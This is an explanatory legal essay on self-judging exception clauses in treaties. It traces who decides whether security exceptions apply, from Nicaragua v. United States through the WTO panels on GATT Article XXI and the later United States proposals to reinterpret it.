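# Reviewable triggers and self-judged necessity in exception clauses

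## What are the parts of an exception clause, and who can be made the judge of each?

An exception clause releases a party from a duty when stated conditions hold. Treaties, statutes and contracts often contain them. A government that has promised free trade may keep the right to stop arms shipments in wartime, and one that has promised to help foreign prosecutors may keep the right to refuse when helping would damage its own security. Such clauses make a duty easier to accept, but they also give every party a possible way out of it. It therefore matters a great deal whether the party seeking release or someone else decides if the conditions hold.

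Drafters often settle who judges a clause's conditions with two or three words. If a clause contains "it considers", "in its opinion" or "if it determines", the party relying on it judges at least some of the conditions itself. Lawyers call this wording self-judging. Schill and Briese (2009), in *If the State Considers*, found it in treaties on trade, investment, extradition, arbitration and nuclear weapons. States claim this authority most often over sensitive matters such as national security, and Eichberger (2024), in *Self-judgment in international law*, points out that it leaves room for abuse. Anyone who writes a safety framework, the published policy in which an AI developer links dangerous capabilities to safeguards, faces the same choice.

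### Five parts of one clause

Suppose two countries promise never to restrict grain exports to each other, and add one exception:

> During a harvest failure, a Party may take any measure necessary to protect its essential food supply.

The harvest failure is the trigger, the fact that must exist before the clause applies. The protected interest is the country's essential food supply. The response is whatever the country then does, and "any measure" lets it choose between, say, an export ban, a quota and a tax. The response must also be linked to the interest. A ban on exporting cut flowers, for example, would do nothing for the food supply. Finally, the response must be necessary, which is a stricter test than being linked. A ban on grain exports might well help but still be unnecessary, because the country could cheaply buy the missing grain elsewhere.

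Real tribunals divide exception clauses into parts in much the same way. In 2008 a tribunal of ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, decided *Continental Casualty v. Argentina*, in which an American investor challenged measures Argentina took during its 2001–2002 economic crisis. Argentina relied on an exception for measures necessary to maintain public order or protect essential security interests. The tribunal asked separately whether the crisis was the kind of event the exception covered, whether Argentina alone could judge that the exception applied, whether the measures were necessary, and what would follow if the exception did apply. It rejected the investor's argument that "security" meant safety from external threats, and held that a severe economic crisis could qualify. So an outsider can determine the meaning of even the protected interest, which looks like the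 vaguest part of such a clause.

### Moving "it considers" around the clause

The grain clause as it stands has no self-judging words, so a reviewer (any outside body with power to check a party's reliance on the clause) could examine every part of it. The table shows "it considers" added in four different places.

| Position | Wording | The party decides alone | A reviewer may still check |
|---|---|---|---|
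| Before "necessary" | During a harvest failure, a Party may take any measure that it considers necessary to protect its essential food supply. | Whether the measure is needed, and so which measure to choose | Whether the harvest failed; perhaps what counts as essential food supply |
| On the trigger | When it considers that a harvest failure exists, a Party may take any measure necessary to protect its essential food supply. | Whether the harvest failed | The interest, the link and necessity |
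| On the interest | During a harvest failure, a Party may take any measure necessary to protect what it considers its essential food supply. | Which food, and how much of it, is essential | The harvest failure, and whether the measure was necessary to protect the supply so defined |
| Over the whole clause | A Party may take any measure if it considers that a harvest failure exists and that the measure is necessary to protect its essential food supply. | Every condition | At most, whether the party judged in good faith |

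Trade treaties often put the self-judging words before "necessary". The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) allowed any action that a party "considers necessary" for its essential security interests, and then listed circumstances such as arms traffic and war. Schill and Briese read the discretion as certainly covering necessity and possibly covering the security interest too, but not the listed circumstances. It is harder to keep the party from judging the link between its measure and the interest. A measure that does nothing for the food supply cannot be necessary to protect it, so whoever judges necessity also judges the link. A drafter who wants an outsider to check the link should therefore state it as a separate requirement.

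A 1986 convention between France and Djibouti on help in criminal cases lets the state judge some grounds for refusing help but not others. Under one paragraph a state may refuse help over an offence that it "considers a political offence", which leaves the classification of the offence to that state. The next paragraph permits refusal if the conduct is not a crime under the law of both countries. It has no self-judging words, and a court can check the law of each country. A third paragraph permits refusal if the state "considers" that helping is likely to prejudice its sovereignty, its security or other essential interests, which leaves the state to judge both what those interests are and whether helping threatens them.

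Schill and Briese also class a rule in the 1958 New York Convention as wholly self-judging. It lets a country refuse to enforce a foreign arbitral award if its competent authority "finds" that enforcement would offend public policy. The example is weaker than it looks, because the authority is normally a domestic court with no stake in the outcome, and courts in most countries have read the exception narrowly. A clause can therefore be self-judging between states even when a domestic court makes the decision.

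### Objective review, good-faith review and no review

Suppose one of the two countries bans grain exports after a poor harvest and the other complains. On objective review, the reviewer decides for itself whether the harvest failed and whether the ban was necessary. On good-faith review, it asks whether the government honestly believed the ban was necessary and whether that belief was plausible. A government can pass this second test even if it was wrong about the need for the ban. Where the matter is non-justiciable, no court or tribunal may decide it, and the government's own judgment is final.

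Objective review can be strict or lenient. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), a case between Iran and the United States, the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, treated necessity in self-defence as a strict and objective requirement that left no room for discretion. The emergency clause in the European Convention on Human Rights has no self-judging words, yet in *Ireland v. United Kingdom* (1978) the European Court of Human Rights gave national authorities wide latitude because they are closer to the events. The *Continental Casualty* tribunal also combined an "objective assessment" with a significant margin for the state, according to *Continental Casualty v. Argentina*, a case summary from the International Institute for Sustainable Development.

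In a single case, such latitude can look just like self-judging wording, but Schill and Briese call the first deference and the second discretion. A court chooses to defer and can decline to do so in the next case. The European court, for example, allows states no margin in cases of alleged torture. Discretion comes from the text, and a tribunal that overrides it exceeds its powers. Discretion is therefore much more useful to a party that wants to know in advance how much freedom it has.

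Schill and Briese argue that self-judging wording normally lowers the standard of review without removing the court's jurisdiction, usually leaving the court to review whether the state acted in good faith. The International Court of Justice took that approach to the France–Djibouti convention in 2008. But a reference to good faith can express only an expectation between governments, which is weaker than a tribunal's power to review. Schill, in *Self-Judging Clauses in International Dispute Settlement*, cites the US government's official statement on the 1993 law implementing NAFTA, which described the security exception as self-judging and added that each government would expect the others to apply it in good faith.

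Drafters who want to rule out review altogether generally have to say so explicitly. Letters attached to the economic agreement between India and Singapore, for example, make a party's security decisions "non-justiciable" and bar any arbitral tribunal from reviewing them. An old objection to such arrangements comes from Hersch Lauterpacht, a judge of the International Court of Justice, who wrote in 1957 that a party free to determine whether it has an obligation has undertaken none. He was discussing a declaration that France had drafted by itself, and Schill and Briese answer that in a treaty the other parties have agreed to the wording. Their consent does seem to resolve the doubt about validity, but a party harmed by a dishonest use of the exception still has no tribunal to turn to.

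### Nicaragua v. United States

The leading case on self-judging wording concerned a treaty without such wording. In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States before the International Court of Justice over its support for the contra rebels, the mining of Nicaraguan ports, and attacks on ports and oil installations. The dispute later included the trade embargo that President Reagan ordered on 1 May 1985. Nicaragua based part of its case on a 1956 treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation between the two countries, which contained an exception for measures "necessary to protect" a party's "essential security interests". This exception was Article XXI, the same number as the security exception in the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). The United States invoked the treaty exception early in the proceedings, then took no part in the hearings on the merits.

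In its judgment of 27 June 1986 the Court gave two reasons why it could decide whether the exception applied. First, Article XXIV of the 1956 treaty gave it jurisdiction over any dispute about the treaty's "interpretation or application", and the exception was part of the treaty. Second, the exception covered necessary measures, whereas GATT's exception covers action that a party "considers necessary". The Court therefore concluded that necessity was not "purely a question for the subjective judgment of the party".

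As the wording allowed, the Court asked whether the risk to the security interests was reasonable and whether the measures were "not merely useful but 'necessary'", and it concluded that the exception justified none of them. A measure had to be necessary when it was taken, so the President's finding of May 1985 that Nicaragua posed an extraordinary threat could not justify anything the United States had done before that date. The Court held that the mining and the attacks could not possibly be necessary. As for the embargo, Nicaragua's policies had been consistent for four years, and the United States had criticised them throughout. The Court found no evidence showing how they had become a threat to essential security interests in May 1985.

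An older view held that subject matter alone could prevent judges from deciding such a question. A 1903 treaty between Britain and France excluded disputes over vital interests, independence and honour from arbitration, and more than a hundred later treaty clauses followed its model. In practice, these clauses left each state to decide what fell within the exclusion. As late as 1958, Robert Jennings wrote that an international court "can have no useful opinion" on national security. Jennings later sat in the Nicaragua case and voted against the Court's rejection of the American self-defence plea. The majority relied on the text of the exception, regardless of how sensitive its subject was.

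This led to a presumption that a clause is not self-judging unless its wording makes it so. Schill and Briese defend the presumption because states sign treaties to bind themselves, so a power to opt out on one's own judgment must be clearly expressed. They allow for implied exceptions but expect them to be rare. Tribunals hearing claims over the Argentine crisis confirmed the presumption. Argentina argued that an exception containing only the word "necessary" was self-judging, and the tribunals in *CMS*, *Sempra* and other cases answered that states wanting such a power say so expressly.

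American drafters had by then started to do that. Schill compares two US investment treaties. The 1995 treaty with Albania protects "measures necessary" for essential security interests, while the 1998 treaty with Mozambique protects "measures that it considers necessary" in an otherwise identical sentence. Eichberger treats such redrafting as pushback by states against the courts.

The judgment is a less reliable guide to the effect of "considers" when a clause includes the word. The Court was not deciding a case under GATT, so its remark about GATT's wording was not necessary to its decision. Schill and Briese think the remark suggests that the Court would have declined jurisdiction over a clause worded like GATT's, but the Court's other reason supports the opposite conclusion. If the 1956 exception had read "considers necessary", it would still have been an article of the treaty, and a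 dispute about it would still have fallen under Article XXIV. The extra word would have changed what the Court could review, but the Court would still have had jurisdiction.

### A reviewer with the power to look

The wording of an exception can leave a fact open to review, but it cannot give any body the power to review that fact. Article XXIV supplied that power. People often confuse whether a fact is open to review with whether any body has the power to review it, because court cases usually raise both questions at once.

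The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows what happens when no court is available. A party may withdraw if it "decides" that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give three months' notice and state what the events were. When North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, Russia, Britain and the United States questioned whether its reasons amounted to such events, and the United Nations Security Council urged it to reconsider. North Korea did so after intensive talks with the United States. Schill and Briese interpret this episode mainly as an example of political restraint. Still, the duty to state reasons gave the other governments specific claims to dispute.

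Self-judging words can also apply to a court's jurisdiction. In 1946 the United States accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice except over domestic matters "as determined by" the United States. A state with that reservation might sign an exception clause whose conditions are all open to review, then keep a dispute under it out of court by declaring the matter domestic.

The embargo on Nicaragua is the clearest comparison, because the same measure came before two bodies within four months. Nicaragua had also complained under GATT, and in July 1985 it asked for a panel, the body that heard trade disputes. The United States objected that the GATT exception left each party to judge necessity for itself. It dropped its opposition in October, on the understanding that the panel could not examine or judge whether the United States had validly invoked the exception, or its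 motive for doing so. Nicaragua argued before the panel that the embargo was unnecessary and that there was no emergency, since the two countries were not at war and kept full diplomatic relations. The argument about the emergency concerned a trigger, the sort of fact a reviewer might have checked.

The panel's mandate barred it from reviewing the United States' use of the exception, so it did not decide whether the words "which it considers" would by themselves have prevented review. It could find the United States neither in compliance with its obligations nor in breach of them. Its report, GATT's *United States* (1986), records that Nicaraguan exports to the United States fell from about $47 million in 1984 to $20 million in 1985, and the panel described the damage to Nicaragua's economy as severe. It asked GATT's members how they could prevent excessive use of the exception if its interpretation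 were left entirely to the party invoking it.

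## How far do the words "which it considers" reach in GATT Article XXI?

The 1986 panel on the Nicaragua embargo had no mandate to interpret GATT's security exception. No panel interpreted it until *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, 33 years later, by which time the World Trade Organization (WTO) had taken over GATT and its disputes. Ukraine had complained about Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia by road and rail. Russia replied that the panel had no jurisdiction because Article XXI left the whole matter to Russia's own judgment. Unlike the 1986 panel, this one had ordinary terms of reference, and the WTO's dispute rules contain no special procedure for security cases. It could therefore decide how much of the article the words "which it considers" govern.

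### The text and three ways to read it

Article XXI has three paragraphs. Paragraph (a) lets a member withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, and paragraph (c) protects action under the United Nations Charter. Most of the argument concerns paragraph (b), which consists of a chapeau (the opening words that govern the items below them) and three subparagraphs. Nothing in GATT prevents a member from taking action of the following kind:

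| Part | Wording | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Chapeau | "any action which it considers necessary" to protect "its essential security interests" | The response, the interest and the need for the response |
| Subparagraph (i) | "relating to fissionable materials", or to the materials they come from | Nuclear material |
| Subparagraph (ii) | "relating to the traffic in arms, ammunition and implements of war", or in other goods meant to supply a military establishment | Military supplies |
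| Subparagraph (iii) | "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations" | The situation when the member acts |

A member needs to satisfy only one subparagraph. War or emergency is a trigger, like the harvest failure in the grain clause. The subparagraphs on nuclear material and military supplies instead describe what the action, or the interest behind it, must relate to.

In the English text, no punctuation separates the chapeau from the list, so no mark shows where the member's own judgment stops. The WTO's agreements on services and on intellectual property copy the exception almost word for word, but the services agreement has a colon at that point and the intellectual property agreement has a semicolon (texts reprinted in Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025, *International Trade Law Through the Cases*). The variation looks accidental and is a weak basis for interpreting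 the exception.

The panel's report, WTO's *Russia* (2019), set out three readings:

| Reading | What the member decides alone | What a panel may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Whether the action is necessary | What counts as an essential security interest; whether a subparagraph applies |
| Middle | Necessity, and what its essential security interests are | Whether a subparagraph applies |
| Wide | Both of those, and whether a subparagraph applies | At most, whether the member judged in good faith |

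The European Union, a third party, argued for the narrow reading but would have given members considerable latitude in identifying their interests. Australia thought the phrase covered both the interests and the action. Russia and the United States defended the wide reading. The panel examined the wide reading first because Russia's jurisdictional objection depended on it.

### The panel's case against the wide reading

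The panel began by conceding that the words and grammar of paragraph (b) could support the wide reading. Suppose a library's rules say that members may borrow "any book which they consider suitable for their children published before 1950". Most people would let the librarian check the date, but the syntax does not require this. If the rule ended "relating to their schoolwork" instead, it would be even less clear whether the librarian could check. Grammar therefore permits all three readings, and the case against the wide one must rest on something other than grammar.

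The subparagraphs limit the discretion that the chapeau gives, and the panel next asked what use they would be if the member also decided whether it had met them. Interpreters presume that every part of a treaty has some effect. On the wide reading, a government that raised tariffs on cheese during an ordinary trade quarrel could qualify for the exception by considering the quarrel an emergency. This is good evidence that the list restricts what members may do, but weaker evidence that a panel may review whether they have complied. A member that did not believe there was an emergency would breach the treaty even if no tribunal could rule on it.

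The panel then asked whether an outsider can establish the listed matters, concentrating on subparagraph (iii). The words "taken in time of" require the action to fall within the period of the war or emergency, which can be checked by comparing dates. War means armed conflict, and its existence is also a matter of fact. The other two subparagraphs use the words "relating to". The WTO's Appellate Body had already interpreted the same words in GATT's general exceptions as requiring a "close and genuine relationship of ends and means", and the panel treated that relationship as objective too.

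"Emergency in international relations" was harder to interpret. The panel read it in light of the other items in the list, which all concern defence, military matters or public order. It concluded that political or economic differences between members are not enough by themselves to count as an emergency. On the panel's reading, an emergency is a situation of armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability engulfing or surrounding a state.

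This step is persuasive for wars and dates but less so for "heightened tension", which is a matter of degree. Singapore had told the panel that whether an emergency exists is "inherently subjective". An outsider may well be able to determine whether a war is going on, but it does not follow that the treaty gives the outsider that task. The panel's final conclusion covers all three subparagraphs, although the panel gave the nuclear and military-supply items only a few lines.

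The panel also made a broader argument from the treaty's purpose. GATT and the WTO agreements exist to make trade arrangements secure and predictable. The exceptions give members flexibility, which made the agreements acceptable to more governments, but the panel thought that letting a member's obligations depend on a "mere expression" of its own will would contradict the agreements' purpose. Lauterpacht had made a similar objection to self-judging clauses in 1957. The argument is a reason to deny members complete freedom, but it does not show where to draw the line. Allowing panels to review necessity would make trade even more predictable, yet nobody thinks the text permits ordinary review of necessity. The wide reading could also meet the objection if members had to judge honestly and a panel could check that they had.

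Past practice did not help either side much. The panel surveyed what governments had said about Article XXI in GATT and the WTO since 1948 and found no common understanding of its meaning. Most uses of subparagraph (iii) had concerned armed conflict or acute crisis, but the panel gave that pattern no legal weight. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024), which reviews disputes from 1949 onwards, likewise concludes that practice does not support an entirely self-judging reading. The panel also did not rely on the Nicaragua judgment, because the treaty in that case lacked the words "which it considers".

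### The drafting record of 1946 and 1947

WTO panels follow the rules of interpretation in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a treaty's drafting history can confirm a meaning drawn from its text, context and purpose. The panel turned to GATT's drafting history last. GATT's exceptions came from the draft charter of the International Trade Organization, which governments planned after the Second World War but never established.

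The first American draft, of September 1946, put security measures and measures to protect public morals in a single list of exceptions to the charter's chapter on trade policy. A February 1947 version kept this arrangement and already contained the phrase about war or other emergency, but no wording that left any judgment to the member. The early drafts also allowed some disputes over the security items to go to the International Court of Justice. In May 1947 the United States proposed moving the security items to the end of the charter so that they would apply to all of it.

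The words "which it considers" come from an American proposal of 4 July 1947. The WTO panel relied on the legal scholar Kenneth Vandevelde, who had studied the delegation's internal papers, for the debate behind the proposal. Some delegates wanted to preserve American freedom of action, while others feared that other countries would abuse the same freedom. The delegation rejected a proposal by the War Department's representative to give each member an independent power to interpret the exception, free of the charter's dispute procedures.

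The delegation also had to choose between two wordings. One would have covered action that a member "may consider to be necessary and to relate to" the listed subjects, so the member would also have judged whether its action related to them. The other kept the older words "relating to", which the delegates understood to let the member judge only necessity. One opponent of the freer wording said it would be better to "abandon all work on the Charter" than to provide such an escape. The delegation voted for the narrower wording.

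The US delegation's internal papers are the most direct evidence on the question, because they show that the drafters of the exception considered wording that would have produced the wide reading and rejected it. But these were one delegation's private deliberations, and the other governments agreed only to the text. The United States has since argued that the same papers support its own view.

The discussion among governments on 24 July 1947 is better evidence of their shared understanding. The Dutch delegate worried that the exception might be "a very big loophole". Some peace treaties were still unsigned, so a country could claim an emergency and protect its farmers on that ground. The American delegate answered that an exception for any measure relating to security "would permit anything under the sun". The delegate said the limitation in the item on war and emergency was "primarily in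 the time", and gave the years before American entry into the Second World War as an example of an emergency. The delegate added that a member must be able to determine for itself what its security interests are. This supports distinguishing the interest, which the member defines, from the situation, which limits when the member can use the exception. The delegate did not say who would decide whether the situation existed.

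Australia then asked whether the charter's dispute procedures would still apply once the exception had moved to the end. The American delegate replied that the procedures covered every article, but that nobody could claim that action taken under the security article violated the charter. A member harmed by such action could still seek "redress of some kind", the delegate said. Australia was satisfied and made no reservation. Both sides of the debate have drawn on the American reply ever since.

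The panel concluded from this that security measures remain subject to dispute settlement. The United States infers that the only proper complaint is a non-violation claim, in which a member accepts that a measure is lawful but argues that the measure has deprived it of a benefit the treaty led it to expect. This reading fits the delegate's words quite well. But the delegate was speaking of action "not in conflict with the terms" of the exception, and someone would first have to establish that the action met those terms.

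Later in July, a subcommittee also deleted the clause that sent security questions to the International Court of Justice, which the panel recorded only in a footnote. The deletion gives the United States' position some support, but it does not show that the drafters wanted no review at all, because the general dispute procedures remained.

The panel concluded at paragraph 7.101 of its report that "which it considers" does not extend to the subparagraphs. A member's action must "objectively be found" to meet the requirements of one of them. This reading was grammatically possible but not required, and the argument from purpose ruled out little more than complete freedom for members. The conclusion rests mainly on the limiting function of the list and on the wording chosen in July 1947.

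### What the panel left to the member

The panel did not choose between the narrow and middle readings in paragraph 7.101. It returned to them after finding that an emergency existed. It said that essential security interests are narrower than security interests in general, and concern protecting a state's territory and people from external threats and maintaining order at home. Which particular interests matter depends on the state's situation and perceptions, so the panel left it "in general" to each member to define them. This is close to the middle reading, except that the panel required members to define their interests in good faith.

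The panel reasoned that if the words "which it considers" have any legal effect, the member itself must judge necessity. Some parties had pointed to an earlier arbitration between Ecuador and the European Communities over bananas, where the arbitrators reviewed a judgment that the treaty gave to a party with the words "if that party considers". The panel distinguished that case because the provision there also required the party to apply stated principles in making its judgment. Article XXI contains no such requirement.

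### The American reading

The fullest statement of the wide reading is the *First Written Submission of the United States of America* (2021), which the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) filed in Hong Kong's challenge to an American rule requiring Hong Kong goods to be marked "China". Its central claim is that the words from "which it considers" to the end of each subparagraph form a single relative clause, so the member's judgment extends to every element. USTR called this the only grammatically correct reading of the English text. In an earlier case about steel and aluminium tariffs, USTR had explained that under subparagraph (iii) the member takes action that it considers both necessary and "taken in time of war or other emergency".

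The claim is stronger because the 2019 panel accepted that the words could have the meaning the United States gives them, and interpretation under the Vienna Convention starts from ordinary meaning. The panel then turned to what it called the "logical structure" of the provision, and USTR objected that it had substituted this structure for the text.

USTR also answered the argument that the list would be useless, saying that the subparagraphs guide a member's exercise of its own rights. A duty in the WTO's dispute rules works this way. Before bringing a case, a member "shall exercise its judgment" about whether the case would be fruitful. A panel rejected Saudi Arabia's argument that Qatar had not done so, because the rule gives complainants discretion. A treaty can therefore require a member to make a judgment without authorizing a panel to redo it.

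Two more arguments come from other provisions. First, paragraph (a) lets a member withhold security information, so a panel might lack the facts to test a claim under paragraph (b), and a member might have to give up its right to withhold information in order to rely on paragraph (b). Second, the drafters of the WTO's dispute rules said so expressly when they wanted a panel to check what a member "considers", as in the rules on non-violation claims.

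These arguments are serious, but not all of them apply to the subparagraphs. The rule about fruitful cases shows that a limit can be self-policed, but it governs a member's own decision to litigate, whereas a war is a public event that other governments can observe. For the same reason, paragraph (a) hinders review of a government's reasons more than review of whether a war is going on. In the Ukraine case, Russia was unwilling to describe the emergency openly, but the panel established its existence largely from United Nations resolutions.

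The grammatical argument is also weaker than USTR claimed. A government can consider an action necessary, but it takes the action at a particular time, and "considers taken in time of war" is barely grammatical. If the drafters had wanted "considers" to introduce a second judgment, they would naturally have added "and", as in the wording the American delegation rejected in 1947.

Even if the wide reading were right, it would not by itself establish the United States' position that a panel may only note that a member has invoked the exception. Self-judging words usually leave room for good-faith review. In the Ukraine case, the United States first wrote that the panel lacked authority to review Russia's use of the exception. It later accepted that the panel had jurisdiction but called the dispute non-justiciable, because there were no legal criteria for judging what a member considers its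 essential security interests to be. The claim that there are no legal criteria may be true of security interests, but it is much less convincing for "war" or "fissionable materials".

### The French and Spanish texts

GATT is equally authentic in English, French and Spanish, and the Vienna Convention requires the meaning that best reconciles the versions where they differ. The differences help to show whether the list describes the action or the security interests. In English, "relating to" could describe either. USTR preferred the interests for subparagraphs (i) and (ii), which would have tied those items closely to a phrase the member interprets for itself.

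The Spanish text does not allow the list to be read as describing the interests. Its chapeau ends with a comma and the word *relativas* ("relating"), which introduces the whole list. *Relativas* is feminine plural, so it agrees with *medidas* (measures) and cannot agree with the masculine *intereses* (interests). The French text is ambiguous in subparagraphs (i) and (ii), but in (iii) the participle *appliquées* is feminine, so it describes the measures.

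USTR called the Spanish features idiosyncrasies and offered a reading that reconciled the three languages. It accepted that the list might describe the action in all three, but maintained that the list was still part of a single clause governed by "which it considers". It also pointed to the Spanish subjunctive *estime* and the French future *estimera*, which suggest a member's belief more than an objective fact.

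The verbs show that the judgment of necessity is subjective, which was never in doubt. The concession that the list describes the action weakens the American reading more than USTR acknowledged, because the list then looks like a second condition alongside "which it considers necessary", as the publication date is in the library's rule. The comma in the Spanish text shows this separation.

Panels in the steel case and the Hong Kong case reported in December 2022, and both rejected the conclusion USTR had drawn from the three texts. The steel panel did not find, on the evidence and arguments before it, that the United States had taken its measures in time of war or other emergency (WTO, 2022). The Hong Kong panel likewise decided for itself that there was no such emergency. Neither panel could have made its finding if subparagraph (iii) were left to the United States to judge, whichever words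 the list describes.

### Where the disagreement stands in 2026

WTO members adopted the Ukraine report in April 2019, but the 2022 reports have a weaker status because US appeals blocked their adoption. The United States rejected the steel report on the day it appeared. A USTR spokesman, quoted by the Third World Network, said the WTO had "no authority to second-guess" a member's response to security threats. The United States then appealed to the Appellate Body, which had lacked enough members to hear appeals since December 2019. Even an adopted report does not formally bind later panels.

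Since then the United States has tried to settle the question outside litigation. In January 2023 it told WTO members that it would seek an authoritative interpretation of Article XXI, which is a decision by the members on what the text means. It made a formal proposal in December 2024, at the end of the Biden administration, according to IELP Blog's *The U.S. Proposal on How to Handle Disputes on Essential Security Measures* (2024).

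The Trump administration renewed the proposal in March 2026 in *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform*, which asks for an interpretation covering GATT and the parallel exceptions for services and intellectual property. Each member would determine for itself both whether its action is necessary and whether one of the circumstances in the subparagraphs is present. A panel would only note that the member had invoked the exception. Leaving the circumstances to the member's judgment would have substantially the same effect as the wording the American delegation rejected in July 1947.

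The paper argues that litigation over security is futile because no government will withdraw a measure it considers necessary for its security. Experience partly supports this, but whether members will comply with rulings has little bearing on what the 1947 text means. The paper adds that many bilateral and regional agreements reflect the American understanding. Some do so in much more explicit words, such as the India–Singapore letters that call security decisions "non-justiciable", and the need for those words suggests that GATT's wording does not have the same effect.

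It is also unclear what a harmed member would get in return. Under the 2024 proposal, such members could seek a rebalancing of trade concessions through non-violation claims. IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) asks whether the Trump administration still regards those claims as the proper remedy, since the March paper's passage on security does not mention them.

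The American interpretation of Article XXI would be difficult to adopt. Under Article IX of the agreement that created the WTO, an authoritative interpretation needs the votes of three quarters of the members. Those votes may be hard to get, since China welcomed the 2022 steel ruling and the European Union had argued in the Ukraine case that panels can fully review whether an emergency exists. Members also may not use an interpretation to avoid the rules on amending the treaty, and opponents could say that the American text amends Article XXI rather than interpreting it.

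Reform talks continued through October 2026 on four tracks, which WTO (2026) lists as decision-making, foundational issues, development and a level playing field. Essential security has no track of its own. Trade β Blog (2026) described the wider negotiations as "rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement".

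## What do reviewers check once the clause has been divided?

The Ukraine panel decided that a member judges necessity for itself while a panel checks the subparagraphs. It then had to apply that division to the facts, and panels in three later WTO disputes have had to do the same. In all four disputes, the respondent relied on an emergency in international relations and not on the items about nuclear material or military supplies.

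| Dispute | Measure | Was there an emergency? | Was the measure a plausible response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine against Russia (2019) | Limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia | Yes | Yes |
| Qatar against Saudi Arabia (2020) | Steps that kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers | Yes | Yes |
| Qatar against Saudi Arabia (2020) | Failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster | Yes | No |
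| China and others against the United States (2022) | Tariffs on steel and aluminium | No | Not reached |
| Hong Kong against the United States (2022) | Rule that Hong Kong goods carry the label "China" | No | Not reached |

### The emergency between Russia and Ukraine

The Ukraine panel defined an emergency broadly, but a political or economic quarrel, however urgent, qualifies only if it gives rise to defence or military interests, or to interests in maintaining law and public order. A dispute over fishing quotas that led two governments to recall their ambassadors would probably not qualify.

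Before applying the definition, the panel had to work out which emergency Russia meant. In its first submission, Russia mentioned only an emergency that had arisen in 2014, and Ukraine replied that this did not meet Russia's burden of proof. At the second hearing, Russia asked a "hypothetical question", which was whether it would be an emergency if there was unrest near a member's border, the neighbouring country lost control of that border, refugees crossed it, and other countries imposed sanctions without United Nations approval. When the panel asked how closely this matched the facts, Russia's representative pointed to a paragraph in a report that Ukraine had submitted to the WTO in 2016. The paragraph mentioned the annexation of Crimea and "the military conflict in the east". The panel used it to identify the situation, but not as evidence that the situation was an emergency.

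According to the WTO report, the panel used public records to decide whether there had been an emergency. A UN General Assembly resolution of March 2014 showed that relations between Russia and Ukraine had become a matter of international concern. Another, of December 2016, referred to the Geneva Conventions, which apply in armed conflict. Several countries had also imposed sanctions on Russia. The panel found that an emergency had existed since 2014. Russia introduced its restrictions in November 2014, January 2016 and July 2016, all during the emergency.

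The panel considered it irrelevant who was responsible for the emergency. This made the finding easier to reach, since the panel did not have to rule on the conflict itself. It also allowed Russia to rely on an emergency that arose partly from its own occupation of Crimea, which the General Assembly had condemned.

The United States complained, in a statement that Weiler and colleagues reprint, that the panel had made Russia's case for it. The complaint has some merit, because Russia had offered little more than hints. But Ukraine had filed both General Assembly resolutions as exhibits, and the panel could hardly have ignored them.

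### Two American defences that failed

In March 2018 the United States imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium. According to Third World Network, the Commerce Department had found that imports were displacing American steel and hurting the industry, and that these effects, together with global excess capacity, were "weakening our internal economy". Before the WTO, the United States maintained that only it could judge whether the security exception applied. It did not argue that an emergency actually existed until near the end of the case. *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2023) calls this turn curious, and the complainants objected to the delay.

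The steel panel looked for a situation comparable to war in the gravity of its impact on international relations. Sekine, in *Security Exception Clauses under Free Trade Agreements*, summarises why the American case failed. The displacement of domestic production and the harm to the industry might explain why the United States considered tariffs necessary, but they were domestic conditions and did not show an emergency between states. Global excess capacity was an international problem, but the panel did not think it amounted to an emergency.

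The American evidence on this point was weak. The WTO report describes two statements from 2018, one from the chair of a ministerial meeting of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and one from the G7 summit. Both expressed serious concern about excess capacity and urged governments to cooperate on it. Such cooperation is poor evidence of a crisis between governments. International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232 Tariffs* (2022) asks whether the United States would have done better by naming a different emergency. The panel left that question open because it ruled only on the evidence and arguments before it.

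The Hong Kong case was closer. In July 2020, after China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, the American president determined that the territory was no longer autonomous enough to justify separate treatment. The United States then required goods made there to carry the label "China". The panel first found that this breached GATT's rule on origin marks, because goods from other places could be labelled with the name of the place where they were made. The United States argued that the erosion of freedom and democracy in Hong Kong threatened its essential security interests.

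This panel wrote its own definition, which the WTO report sets out. The English text of GATT uses the word "emergency", while the French and Spanish texts refer to grave international tension. Reading them together, the panel required a situation of the utmost gravity, in effect "a breakdown or near-breakdown" in relations between states or other participants in international relations, with war as the extreme case. The panel expected that defence, military or public-order interests would normally be at stake but, unlike the Ukraine panel, did not require this. The breakdown could also involve countries other than the two in the dispute.

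The panel therefore studied how events in Hong Kong had affected international relations, and did not judge the events themselves. There was evidence of serious strain. The United States had suspended or ended extradition arrangements and authorised sanctions on individuals, Canada had suspended its extradition treaty, and the European Union had adopted measures on sensitive exports, extradition and visas. Twenty-one governments had signed a statement about attacks on press freedom.

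But the American documents also showed that much of the relationship had survived. Congress had excluded import restrictions from the sanctions it authorised in 2020 and stated that the law did not authorise military force. Agreements on taxation, parcel delivery and air services remained in place, and Hong Kong still belonged to 24 international bodies separately from China. Hong Kong also pointed out that American customs officers still treated its goods as Hong Kong goods when assessing duties. The panel concluded that the situation had not "escalated to a threshold of requisite gravity" (quoted in The Star, *WTO rules for Hong Kong in its trade dispute with US*, 2022). The American government said it would keep the marking rule anyway.

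### Good faith in *Djibouti v. France*

Both American defences failed at the trigger, so neither panel had to consider the part of the exception that the United States could judge for itself. The leading decision on how a court reviews such a judgment is *Djibouti v. France*, a case outside trade law that the International Court of Justice decided in June 2008.

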